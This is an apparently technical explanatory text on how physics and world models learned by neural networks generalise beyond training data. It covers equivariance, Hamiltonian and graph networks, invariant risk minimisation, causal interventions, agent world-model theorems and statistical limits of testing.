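If we turn a whole experiment by 90 degrees, its outcome turns by 90 degrees too. A network f with this property is equivariant. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, write the condition as

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is any input and g is any transformation from a chosen set, such as the rotations.

*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) illustrates rotational equivariance with Newton's second law. If forces F₁ and F₂ act on a body of mass m, its acceleration is (F₁ + F₂)/m. Rotating both forces by R gives (RF₁ + RF₂)/m, which is the original acceleration rotated by R. Ordinary networks usually lack this property. For instance, ReLU leaves the vector (1, 1) unchanged, but after a half-turn the vector is (−1, −1), which ReLU maps to (0, 0).

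Equivariance lets a network treat an unseen direction as a familiar one. If y is a new situation and g⁻¹ is the transformation that undoes g, the condition gives

f(y) = g·f(g⁻¹·y).

Suppose every ball in the training clips moves right, and the test ball y moves up. Let g be a quarter-turn anticlockwise. Then g⁻¹·y is a ball moving right, as in training, and the network's prediction for y is its prediction for g⁻¹·y, rotated by g. The network is therefore exactly as accurate for y as for g⁻¹·y. The same argument applies to new positions, using shifts, and to mirrored scenes, using reflections.

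Rotations, shifts and reflections all preserve speed, so they don't help with a ball at speed 6. The rule that halves speeds above 4 treats all directions alike, so a rotation-equivariant network could learn it. The laws of mechanics are also the same for an observer moving at constant velocity, and this symmetry would exclude the rule. A ball at speed 6 has speed 3 to an observer moving alongside it at speed 3. This works for an isolated ball, but in a room the observer would also see the walls move backwards at speed 3, which never happens in clips with fixed walls.

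Built-in rotational symmetry causes errors if the environment has a preferred direction. Suppose the input describes only a ball at rest. Rotating the ball about its centre does not change the input, so the predicted acceleration must also stay the same under every rotation. Only zero acceleration meets this condition, so the model predicts that the ball will hover instead of falling. Brehmer and colleagues avoid this by giving the network the direction of gravity as an additional input that rotates with the scene.

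One way to make an ordinary network equivariant is to rotate each input into a standard pose, run the network and rotate the result back. Lippmann and Hamprecht point out that with this method the prediction may jump when the input barely changes. For example, if a tiny dent in a nearly perfect sphere determines its standard pose, smoothing out the dent and making one elsewhere hardly changes the shape but can rotate the pose by a large angle.

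### Conservation of energy

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski proposed Hamiltonian neural networks in 2019 as a way to build in conservation of energy. The state consists of a position q and a momentum p, which is mass times velocity. From these the network computes a single number, H(q, p), which stands for the total energy. Two fixed equations then give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Here ∂H/∂p is the rate at which H changes with p while q stays the same. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the correct function is H = p²/2m + kq²/2. The first equation gives dq/dt = p/m, the velocity, and the second gives dp/dt = −kq, the pull of the spring. Training adjusts H until dq/dt and dp/dt match the data.

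We can check that H stays constant by working out its rate of change along the motion:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)
= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

A rollout cannot gain or lose energy as measured by H, apart from small errors due to finite time steps. This is true for any H, even that of an untrained network. Conserving this energy addresses drifting orbits more directly than the training noise that Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used.

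However, the learned H may differ from the real energy outside the training range. The force that returns a pendulum to the vertical is proportional to the sine of its angle. For swings of up to 10 degrees, a force proportional to the angle is within about 0.5% of this, so a network trained on them could easily learn that simpler rule. At 90 degrees the simpler rule gives a force 57% too large, so the network would predict the wrong swing even while conserving its own H perfectly.

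The method does not work for systems with friction. If friction slows the mass on the spring with a force of −cp, the real energy changes at a rate of −cp²/m, so it falls whenever the mass is moving. Wherever the mass starts, it comes to rest at the same point. Because a Hamiltonian network keeps H constant along every path, H would need the same value at every starting state as at this resting point. But if H is the same everywhere, its derivatives are zero and nothing moves. A Hamiltonian network trained on such data can therefore only fit the data approximately, and in a long rollout its spring will typically keep swinging after the real one has stopped. Adding a learned friction term solves this, but the network then has to learn from data how fast energy is lost.

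### Interactions between objects

A graph network applies one small network to every pair of objects and adds the results. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) matches these steps to mechanics. The result for each pair, called a message, corresponds to a force, and summing the messages corresponds to the principle that forces add. This match is an example of algorithmic alignment, and it lets the network generalise to new numbers and arrangements of objects.

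The design assumes that the force between two objects does not depend on other objects. This assumption often fails in molecules, so some graph networks for chemistry, such as GemNet-OC, base each message on four atoms. A graph network can also fail at unfamiliar distances, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues found, because the small network that computes each message still has to extrapolate the force law to those distances.

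Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, dealt with this second problem by turning the learned force into a formula. They first fitted a neural network simulator to the observed paths of the Sun, planets and moons. They then applied symbolic regression to the part of the simulator that computes the force. The search found a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the method also recovered the masses of the bodies. (Orbits alone determine only relative masses, because doubling every mass and halving the gravitational constant leaves the orbits unchanged.)

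Vafa and colleagues ran a similar search on the force predictions of their transformer, which had no separate part for forces, and got a different formula from each of five samples. Lemos and colleagues' result is good evidence that a network can find the inverse-square law if its structure suits the problem, but weaker evidence that it would find this structure unaided.

### A video model that extrapolates

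For video, a designer also has to decide how the model gets from pixels to positions. The coordinate-based video model of Li and colleagues does this in four steps:

1. A convolutional network converts each of the three opening frames into a set of maps that mark visual features. For each map, the model records the centre and spread of the marked area. These numbers are the coordinates.
2. The model subtracts successive coordinates to get velocities, then subtracts successive velocities to get an acceleration.
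3. A small network predicts how much the acceleration changes. A fixed calculation adds this change to the acceleration, the acceleration to the velocity and the velocity to the coordinates. The model repeats this step for every new frame.
4. A decoder draws each new frame by shifting the parts of the last opening frame to their new coordinates.

For the ball at speed 6, the first three positions are 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2. Both velocities are 0.6, so the acceleration is 0. If the small network predicts no change, the next position is 2.8, as the law of inertia requires. The model calculates the speed from the positions instead of having to recognise it, so it doesn't matter that 6 is outside the training range.

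Li and colleagues trained on speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.4. They tested on speeds down to 0.05 and up to 6, and on radii from 0.6 to 2. The baseline was the smallest diffusion transformer from Kang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows position errors for models trained on one task each.

| Task | Baseline, inside range | Baseline, outside | Coordinate model, inside range | Coordinate model, outside |
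|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform motion | 0.081 | 0.705 | 0.044 | 0.046 |
| Thrown ball | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Ball growing or shrinking as it moves | 0.067 | 0.246 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.075 |
| Collision | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.051 | 0.078 |

The coordinate model has 4.1 million parameters and the baseline 106 million, so size does not explain the difference.

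In the first three tasks, the acceleration never changes, so the small network only has to output zero. Because the designers supplied the law, good results on these tasks mainly show that the model can extract coordinates from unfamiliar scenes. Bounces and collisions do require learning. The model's error outside the training range rose most on these tasks, but it stayed far below the baseline's.

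The fixed calculation also reduced error inside the training range. When a single model learned all five tasks, removing the calculation raised the average error in that range from 0.050 to 0.494. The altered model mixed up the tasks, for example by showing balls moving downwards in clips of horizontal motion.

In a few further examples, a model trained only on red balls moving right correctly predicted a blue square moving left. Li and colleagues tested only simulated scenes with simple objects, and they warn that the coordinates may not be expressive enough for richer ones. The coordinates record where things are but not what they look like, so the model may also fail if an object changes colour.

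### Equations and programs

A formula extends beyond the data because its form determines its value for every input. If symbolic regression finds d = 4.9t² from falls lasting up to 2 seconds, the formula gives 78.4 metres at 4 seconds, which is correct if there is no air resistance. The ReLU network in the earlier example extrapolated in a straight line and predicted 58.8 metres.

A wrong formula can be extrapolated just as easily as a correct one, and nothing in it indicates where it stops being valid. Suppose air resistance limits the falling body to 50 metres per second, roughly the top speed of a skydiver. After 2 seconds the body has fallen 19.1 metres, and the formula gives 19.6. A search that favours short formulas would probably accept the formula if the measurements were slightly noisy. After 30 seconds the formula gives 4,410 metres, but the body has fallen only about 1,320.

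A code world model expresses the rule as a program instead. A language model writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The developer runs the function on recorded examples, sends the mistakes back to the language model and repeats this until the program matches the recordings. For a ball in a box, the program might add the velocity times the time step to the position, and reverse the velocity at a wall. The same program would work at speed 6.

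A program with the extra line "if the speed is above 4, halve it" would match the same recordings. A language model is unlikely to write that line, because its training data includes a great deal of human physics. This resembles Goodman's solution to the grue problem, which is to prefer concepts with a long record of use. The preference helps in familiar environments but could mislead in a game whose designer has changed the physics. Programs also need a state that someone can list, which is easy for balls in a box and hard for spilled milk.

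Language models can now draw on far more physics than such programs need. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right with internet access, at an average cost of under $3 per problem, and 92% without it. One problem was to calculate the size of the disturbances in air or water flowing over a flat plate, which requires solving the equations of fluid motion numerically.

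In these problems, the solver derives consequences from established theory, whereas a world model has to infer the law from observed motion. Chandra and colleagues note that building theories is the main aim of theoretical physics and that a well-defined calculation comes late in the process. A near-perfect score is therefore little evidence that a language model could infer an unknown law from recordings, but it suggests that a language model could often write the simulator once someone has identified the laws and the state.

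*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes 43 problems about what follows when a theory's conditions are changed. Without tools, five language models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. They solved between 49% and 68% of the problems that asked for derivations of published results, so at least one model did better on the problems with changed conditions.

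### Rewards that check Newton's laws

Developers can also train a video generator further with a reward for obeying physics, without changing its architecture. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, did this with the open video generator OpenSora. They first fine-tuned it on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying through the air or sliding on ramps, all with constant acceleration.

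To check a generated clip, a separate program estimates the optical flow φ, which is how far each pixel moves between frames and serves as a measure of velocity. Under constant acceleration, velocity changes by the same amount in every frame, so

φ(t+1) − 2φ(t) + φ(t−1) = 0.

For example, velocities of 3, 5 and 7 pixels per frame give 7 − 10 + 3 = 0. The further the result is from zero, the lower the reward.

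An object that doesn't move also satisfies the equation. When Le and colleagues used this reward alone, the average speed in the videos fell by two thirds, and some objects vanished. They therefore added a second reward, which they call a mass reward but which actually measures how close the visual features of each clip are to those of a simulated one.

The tests outside the training range used throws from greater heights, steeper throws and ramps, faster starts up the ramps, and friction up to 25% higher or lower. The table compares the generator before and after training with both rewards.

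| Generator | Velocity error, inside range | Velocity error, outside | Acceleration error, inside range | Acceleration error, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.279 | 0.423 | 3.32 | 6.15 |
| With both rewards | 0.263 | 0.382 | 3.04 | 5.16 |

Outside the range, the rewards reduced velocity error by 10% and acceleration error by 16%, compared with 6% and 8% inside it. But the errors outside the range were still larger than the original generator's errors inside it. On 361 videos of real falling objects, the rewards reduced the two errors by only 2.4% and 1.4%.

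These results don't show that the physical rule caused the improvement on new conditions. Within the training range, an older reward that compared the optical flow with that of a simulated clip reduced acceleration error by 18%, more than the new rewards did, though it did not reduce velocity error. Le and colleagues did not report its performance outside that range.

The equation also covers only part of the law. It allows any constant acceleration, so a ball that falls as slowly as on the Moon gets the full reward. It would penalise a correct bounce, because the ball's velocity changes abruptly when it hits the ground. Unlike a built-in symmetry, a reward does not guarantee that the generator will obey the constraint, because it affects the generator only through the clips produced in training.

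### Structure or scale

Some researchers think that built-in structure will matter less as models grow. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but eventually loses to general methods with more compute. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of biological molecules without built-in symmetry under rotations and shifts, because its developers found that the architecture didn't need it.

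Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one on simulated rigid objects that fall and collide, increasing the training compute a thousandfold. The equivariant transformer had about half the error at every level of compute. When data were scarce, training the ordinary transformer on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the scenes (data augmentation) closed the gap. The comparison measures compute in theoretical operations, but training times for the same number of operations could differ by a factor of ten.

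Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the benefit of symmetry grows with scale. They studied interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. The error followed a power law,

error = F · C^(−γ),

where C is the training compute, F is a constant and γ determines how quickly the error falls. The last column of the table is calculated from γ.

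| Network | Treatment of rotations | γ | Error left after ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | None built in | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the input | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotations don't change | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features | 0.40 | 40% |

Adding a loss term that penalised the ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not change γ. The networks differ in other ways, so symmetry may not explain the whole difference in γ. But within eSEN, more detailed directional features also increased γ.

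*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports a different conclusion, based on PET, a model with no built-in rotation symmetry. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 at identifying stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN, and predicted vibrations in crystals more accurately. On a set of molecules, a smaller version predicted energies more accurately than eSEN in all seven categories and forces in five. PET needed more passes through the data, but each pass took less computation. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) also reports that an ordinary transformer can learn interatomic potentials.

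The two findings are compatible if the ordinary graph network of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh was a weaker design than PET. Their experiments also included only models that fit on one graphics processor. Lippmann and Hamprecht consider the evidence conflicting and advise against a general rule for or against built-in symmetry. Even clear accuracy results would only partly show whether built-in symmetry helps in new situations. When a dataset already contains molecules in every orientation, accuracy on it barely measures how much exact symmetry helps with unfamiliar orientations.

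PET also has some built-in physical structure, although it is called "unconstrained". Its final version computes forces from an energy, so the forces conserve energy. Bigi and colleagues found that models that predict forces directly run two to three times faster, but often perform worse in practical calculations even when their test accuracy is as good. They therefore used direct force prediction only in the first stage of PET's training on materials.

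They also estimated how many altered copies of each example a model would need to learn a symmetry from data. Rotations would take about 20,000 copies, which is feasible, especially as large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in different orientations. Learning to ignore the order in which 30 neighbouring atoms are listed would take 30! copies, or about 3 × 10³². No finite number is enough for shifts through unlimited space, because a model trained on one range of positions could still fail outside it. Nearly all modern interatomic potentials, including PET, therefore build in the symmetries for order and position.

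## Learning what stays constant from varied data and interventions

Developers can build a symmetry into a network only if they already know the environment has it. Otherwise, they can collect data from several environments, such as different laboratories, cities or simulator settings, and look for what stays the same. A law of motion holds in all of them, while a shortcut usually works better in some than in others.

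For example, Kang and colleagues' clips showed slow red balls and fast blue ones, so colour predicted speed. If a second set of clips had included many fast red balls, the relation between colour and speed would have differed between the two sets, but the velocity in the opening frames would have predicted the later positions equally well in both.

Developers usually shuffle data from different environments together before training. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that this discards information about which relations vary between environments, so their method keeps each environment's data separate.

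### Predicting from a cause and from an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three quantities:

X₁ = random noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + random noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + random noise with variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The task is to predict Y by multiplying either X₁ or X₂ by a coefficient. The best coefficient for X₁ is always 1, while the best one for X₂ is σ²/(σ² + ½), which depends on the environment. The table compares two environments. (With X₂, the squared error happens to equal the coefficient.)

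| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best coefficient for X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Best coefficient for X₂ | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Average squared error using X₁ | 1 | 10 |
| Average squared error using X₂ | 0.67 | 0.95 |

X₂ gives the more accurate prediction in both environments, so ordinary training relies on it heavily. This fails if something other than Y changes X₂. If someone sets X₂ to 100, a model with a coefficient of 0.95 on X₂ predicts that Y is 95, although Y has not changed. The prediction from X₁ is unaffected. If X₁ and X₂ can change in any way, and the noise in Y stays within a fixed range, using X₁ alone with a coefficient of 1 is the only rule with a finite worst-case error.

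In a world model, Y would be the next state. The inputs come before Y, so they cannot include its effects, but a shortcut can still arise when an input and Y share a cause. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because low air pressure affects both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring a storm.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) divides a predictor into two parts. The representation Φ turns the inputs into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. If Rₑ(w, Φ) is the average error in environment e, the objective is to choose Φ and w to

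minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w, Φ),

on condition that, in every training environment, no other w would give a lower error with the same features.

The sum rewards accuracy. Without it, a predictor that always outputs zero would be acceptable, because its features are equally uninformative in every environment. The condition excludes features whose relation to Y varies between environments, such as X₂ in the example, whose best coefficient is 0.67 in one environment and 0.95 in the other.

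Checking this condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment during training. The practical version replaces it with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

Here Φ makes the whole prediction, w is a single number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not reduce the error. For the prediction 0.95·X₂, the slope is zero at σ² = 10 but about 1.6 at σ² = 1, which adds a penalty of about 2.7λ. For the prediction X₁, the slope is zero in both environments.

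Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was below five, but they made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a network that used only the shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. With ordinary training, the network was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. With IRM, it was 70.8% accurate in training and 66.9% in the test. A network trained on grey versions of the images was 73.0% accurate in the test environment.

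This is good evidence that IRM can reject a shortcut, but the researchers designed the problem to suit IRM. There was only one shortcut, and its strength differed between the training environments.

### How many environments are needed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data that mix invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. If the mixing is linear and there are d environmental features, IRM finds the correct predictor when there are more than d training environments. With d or fewer, it generally relies on environmental features, because this gives a lower training error than the correct predictor.

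Suppose there are two environments and two environmental features, A and B. In one environment, when the correct label is "yes", A averages 2 and B averages 1. In the other, A averages 1 and B averages 2. For "no", all the averages have the opposite sign. Neither feature has a constant relation to the label, but the sum A + B averages 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no" in both environments. If the random variation is also the same in both, the condition in IRM does not rule out using the sum. In a third environment, where both features average −1 for "yes", the sum would indicate the wrong label.

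A video can have hundreds of features that vary from place to place, so by this result, excluding them all could take hundreds of environments. The linear guarantee from Arjovsky and colleagues also requires more environments as the problem grows, although two were enough for the coloured digits.

The result for nonlinear data is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments and behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor elsewhere. Its penalty becomes exponentially small as the number of environmental features grows. In an environment different enough from the training environments, it makes the same mistakes as the ordinarily trained predictor. If the relation between the environmental features and the label reverses there, it can be wrong almost every time.

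Like the rule that halves speeds above 4, this predictor is correct on nearly all the training data and wrong outside it. The proof shows that such a predictor can score very well on IRM's practical objective, but not that training would find it. Training environments that covered nearly all the possible ones would solve the problem, but Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ordinary training should then do just as well.

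If no training environment contains a speed above 4, the halving rule satisfies IRM's condition however many environments there are. IRM therefore still needs a suitable inductive bias to generalise outside the combined support of the training environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM. They used seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. They held back one domain at a time for testing and trained on the others.

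When each method's settings were chosen using data from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 66.0% and the best method 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training's average by more than one percentage point, however the settings were chosen.

On the coloured digits, the results depended on how settings such as the penalty strength λ were chosen. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over the domains held back for testing. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM therefore had a large advantage only when researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain, which was supposed to be unseen.

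These results concern image classification, so they do not transfer directly to predicting motion, but there is reason to expect ordinary training to be a strong baseline there too. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that if an available predictor has zero error in every environment, aiming for zero training error is a sensible way to find it, although this may take data from many environments. In a simulator of moving balls, the laws of motion are such a predictor when the opening frames determine the state.

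Developers can also create variety by altering the training examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this as removing features, so developers must know which features are irrelevant. For example, randomly recolouring balls would do no harm, but doing the same to traffic lights would remove information that a model of traffic needs.

### Painting the ball

Sometimes two features occur together in every environment. Suppose a factory paints all its heavy balls blue and all its light balls red. Each training clip shows one of these balls on a scale, then rolling at speed 3 into a stationary ball of mass 1. A blue ball of mass 4 sends the other ball off at speed 4.8, while a red ball of mass 1 sends it off at speed 3. "The result depends on mass" and "the result depends on colour" fit every clip equally well.

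If someone paints a heavy ball red, one collision is enough to decide between the colour rule, which predicts a speed of 3, and the mass rule, which predicts 4.8. More clips from the factory would not help decide between them.

Painting the ball is an intervention, a change made to one part of the environment from outside. Before the intervention, the probabilities are

P(mass, colour, speed) = P(mass) · P(colour | mass) · P(speed | mass).

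Here "speed" is the speed of the struck ball. If someone paints every ball red, only the factor P(colour | mass) changes. The new distribution, written with the symbol "do", is

P(mass, speed | do(colour = red)) = P(mass) · P(speed | mass).

If half the balls are heavy, half the collisions after painting produce a speed of 4.8, because painting a ball red does not change its mass. None of the recorded collisions with balls that the factory painted red produce that speed, because selecting red balls from the recordings also selects light ones.

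If the factory had made a few mistakes, watching might have been enough, because some clips would have shown heavy red balls. But we often can't tell what causes what from observations alone, even when the variables don't match perfectly. Suppose two switches, A and B, are each on half the time and agree 80% of the time. A might influence B, or B might influence A, and both explanations give exactly the same probabilities. We can test this by setting A by hand, because B will still agree with it 80% of the time if A influences B, but only half the time if it doesn't.

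Working out causal relations from data is called causal identification. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that observations alone generally cannot settle which of two variables causes the other, so a learner needs interventions or additional assumptions. One assumption available for world models is that later events do not cause earlier ones. This settles the direction of many relations but does not rule out a common cause of both variables.

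In recordings of skilled behaviour, an action and the outcome that follows it often share a cause. For example, drivers brake hard mainly when a collision is already likely. A world model trained on such recordings could learn that hard braking leads to collisions, and a planner using the model might then avoid braking. Choosing actions at random would remove this false relation from the data, because danger would no longer determine when the car brakes. Random driving is too dangerous on real roads, but developers can do it in a simulator.

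This, along with the greater variety of situations, may help explain why the transformers that Vafa's team trained on random choices formed better world models.

Interventions can also extend the training distribution. A robot that can throw a ball at speed 6 can test directly whether the ball keeps its speed. This doesn't help with situations that nobody can or would want to create, such as a stronger cyclone or a fatal accident.

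### Agents that adapt to many changes

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that makes good decisions under enough different interventions must have learned what causes what. They describe the environment as a causal network, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Utility is a number that measures how well the agent's decision turns out, and regret is the difference between the agent's expected utility and the highest possible expected utility.

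The theorem considers interventions that change a variable regardless of the values of the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, as well as random mixtures of these. If an agent's regret is at most δ under all of them, its decisions determine an approximate causal network over the variables that influence the utility. The network is exact when regret is zero. When δ is small, the errors in the network's probabilities are at most proportional to δ, but weak causal links may be missing.

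The proof shows how to extract the network by offering the agent carefully chosen decisions. Suppose an agent bets on whether a rolling ball will knock over a block, and wins 1 if it is right. We want to find p, the probability that the block falls if someone paints the ball red. We tell the agent that someone will paint the ball red with probability q, and will otherwise bolt the block to the floor. The block then falls with probability qp, so an agent with zero regret bets on a fall when qp exceeds 0.5. If the agent switches its bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

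If the agent switches at the same q with blue paint, its decisions encode that colour makes no difference. If it switches at q = 0.5 with a heavier ball, then p = 1 for that ball, so mass makes a difference. The proof extends this method to every variable that affects the utility.

The theorem requires the best decision to depend on the environment's probabilities, and it has exceptions for finely tuned environments, in which a variable has no effect on the expected utility. It also assumes that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, which makes the result stronger because adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its utility. Forecasting usually meets this condition, but controlling a robot does not. A follow-up paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) argues that the result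 holds without this condition.

The theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions under all these changes, so it cannot show that a particular agent will. To apply it to a ball at speed 6, we would have to assume that the agent decides well when someone sets the speed to 6. Richens and Everitt also point out that rewarding an agent for robust decisions does not help if its training data cannot identify the causal network.

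They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal network is enough to find good decisions under interventions on its variables, even for a new utility function. The result doesn't cover changes that introduce a new variable, such as wind in an environment that never had any.

### Agents that reach many goals

People have long suspected that good control requires a model. The good regulator theorem of 1970 is the best-known attempt to prove this, but a controller that takes the same action in every state can satisfy the theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a more informative result for agents that act over many steps.

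Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes, and every state is reachable from every other. The goals are sequences of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. One can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

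|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, if P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075. Agents that achieve longer goals must therefore encode a more accurate model.

The proof again uses the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose the agent must try the same action 100 times from the same state. It can aim for either at most r successes or more than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 30, the probability of success on each try is about 0.3.

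The agent may still be wrong about rare events. If P = 0.01, with the same n and δ, the bound allows an error of about 0.015. This is larger than P, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. An agent can therefore be good at a wide range of goals without having learned the rare transitions.

Agents whose goals concern only the next state don't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For agents with longer-term goals, the theorem shows that their choices contain the information in a world model, but not that they use a model to plan. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent only partly observes.

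The 2025 theorem covers new goals in an environment whose laws stay the same. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge. Suppose two quantities, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, change within one time step. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows the probability of each combined outcome. If someone starts controlling the pressure directly, the agent also needs to know whether pressure affects temperature, which generally cannot be worked out from those probabilities.

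They tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random actions, and those trained on longer records could achieve longer goals. The average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals that an agent could handle with low average regret. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the extracted models were still fairly accurate on average.

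The experiment is evidence that more interaction gives an agent a better model of a small environment. An agent acting at random can easily explore 20 states, but a robot moving at random in a kitchen would hardly ever pour a glass of water. In larger environments, an agent would need a way to choose informative actions. The transition probabilities also stayed the same, so the experiment did not test whether the extracted models would remain accurate if those probabilities changed.

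## How much a passed test can show

An environment with 20 states and five actions has only 100 combinations of state and action, so a developer can test a world model on all of them. There are far too many possible everyday scenes to test a model on each one, so developers test it on a sample and then have to decide what passing implies about the untested scenes.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all situations, and we test it on n situations picked independently at random. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, we set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

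n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the limit is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million passed tests with no failures.

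The tests have to be independent. Clips from the same recording share the same room, objects and lighting, so a thousand clips cut from ten recordings may provide little more evidence than ten tests. The rule also stops applying if developers correct the model after each failure and then repeat the same tests, because they have fitted the model to those tests.

### When use differs from testing

The limit of 3/n holds only if the situations in use come from the same distribution as the tests. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in testing and q(x) its probability in use. If no situation is more than W times as likely in use as in testing, then

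failure rate in use = Σ q(x) · fail(x) ≤ W · Σ p(x) · fail(x),

where fail(x) is the probability that the model fails in situation x. The last sum is the failure rate in testing, so after n clean tests the limit becomes W × 3/n. For 1,000 tests and W = 50, it is 15%.

A model can pass 1,000 random tests and still fail in 15% of real situations. Suppose that spilled liquid appears in 0.3% of test scenes but in 15% of scenes in a robot's workplace, and that the model fails on every spill and nowhere else. There is a 5% chance that 1,000 random tests include no spill, in which case the model would pass them all. Developers could lower the upper limit on the workplace failure rate to 0.3% if the model passed 50,000 of these tests without a failure, or 1,000 tests sampled from the workplace itself.

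If a situation can occur in use but never in the tests, W is infinite and there is no limit. For example, passing a million tests at speeds from 1 to 4 puts no limit on the failure rate at speed 6.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Developers can also choose tests that systematically cover conditions such as lighting, speed and weight. Six conditions with ten values each make a million combinations. Testing every pair of values takes at least 100 tests, because any two conditions have 100 pairs and each test contains only one of them. For the same reason, testing every triple takes at least 1,000.

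These numbers are so much smaller than a million because one test of six conditions covers 15 pairs at once. A set of tests that includes every combination of t values is called a covering array. For example, four tests are enough to cover every pair of values for three properties of a ball:

| Test | Size | Speed | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | slow | red |
| 2 | small | fast | blue |
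| 3 | large | slow | blue |
| 4 | large | fast | red |

A model that fails only on large, fast, blue balls would pass all four.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of possible t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. In the example with six conditions, 100 tests can cover at most 10% of the three-way combinations and 0.01% of the six-way combinations.

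A second measure in the same paper is the share of combinations in the test data that are missing from the training data. Kang and colleagues trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then tested it on blue balls and red squares. For their test, this measure is 0 for individual colours and shapes, because all of them occurred in training, and 1 for pairs of colour and shape, because none of the tested pairs did.

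Tests can cover most of the range of each condition separately and still miss most combinations of conditions. If tests span 90% of the range of each of 20 conditions, they span only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the whole space. In the other 88%, at least one condition is outside the tested range.

### Do networks fail like ordinary software?

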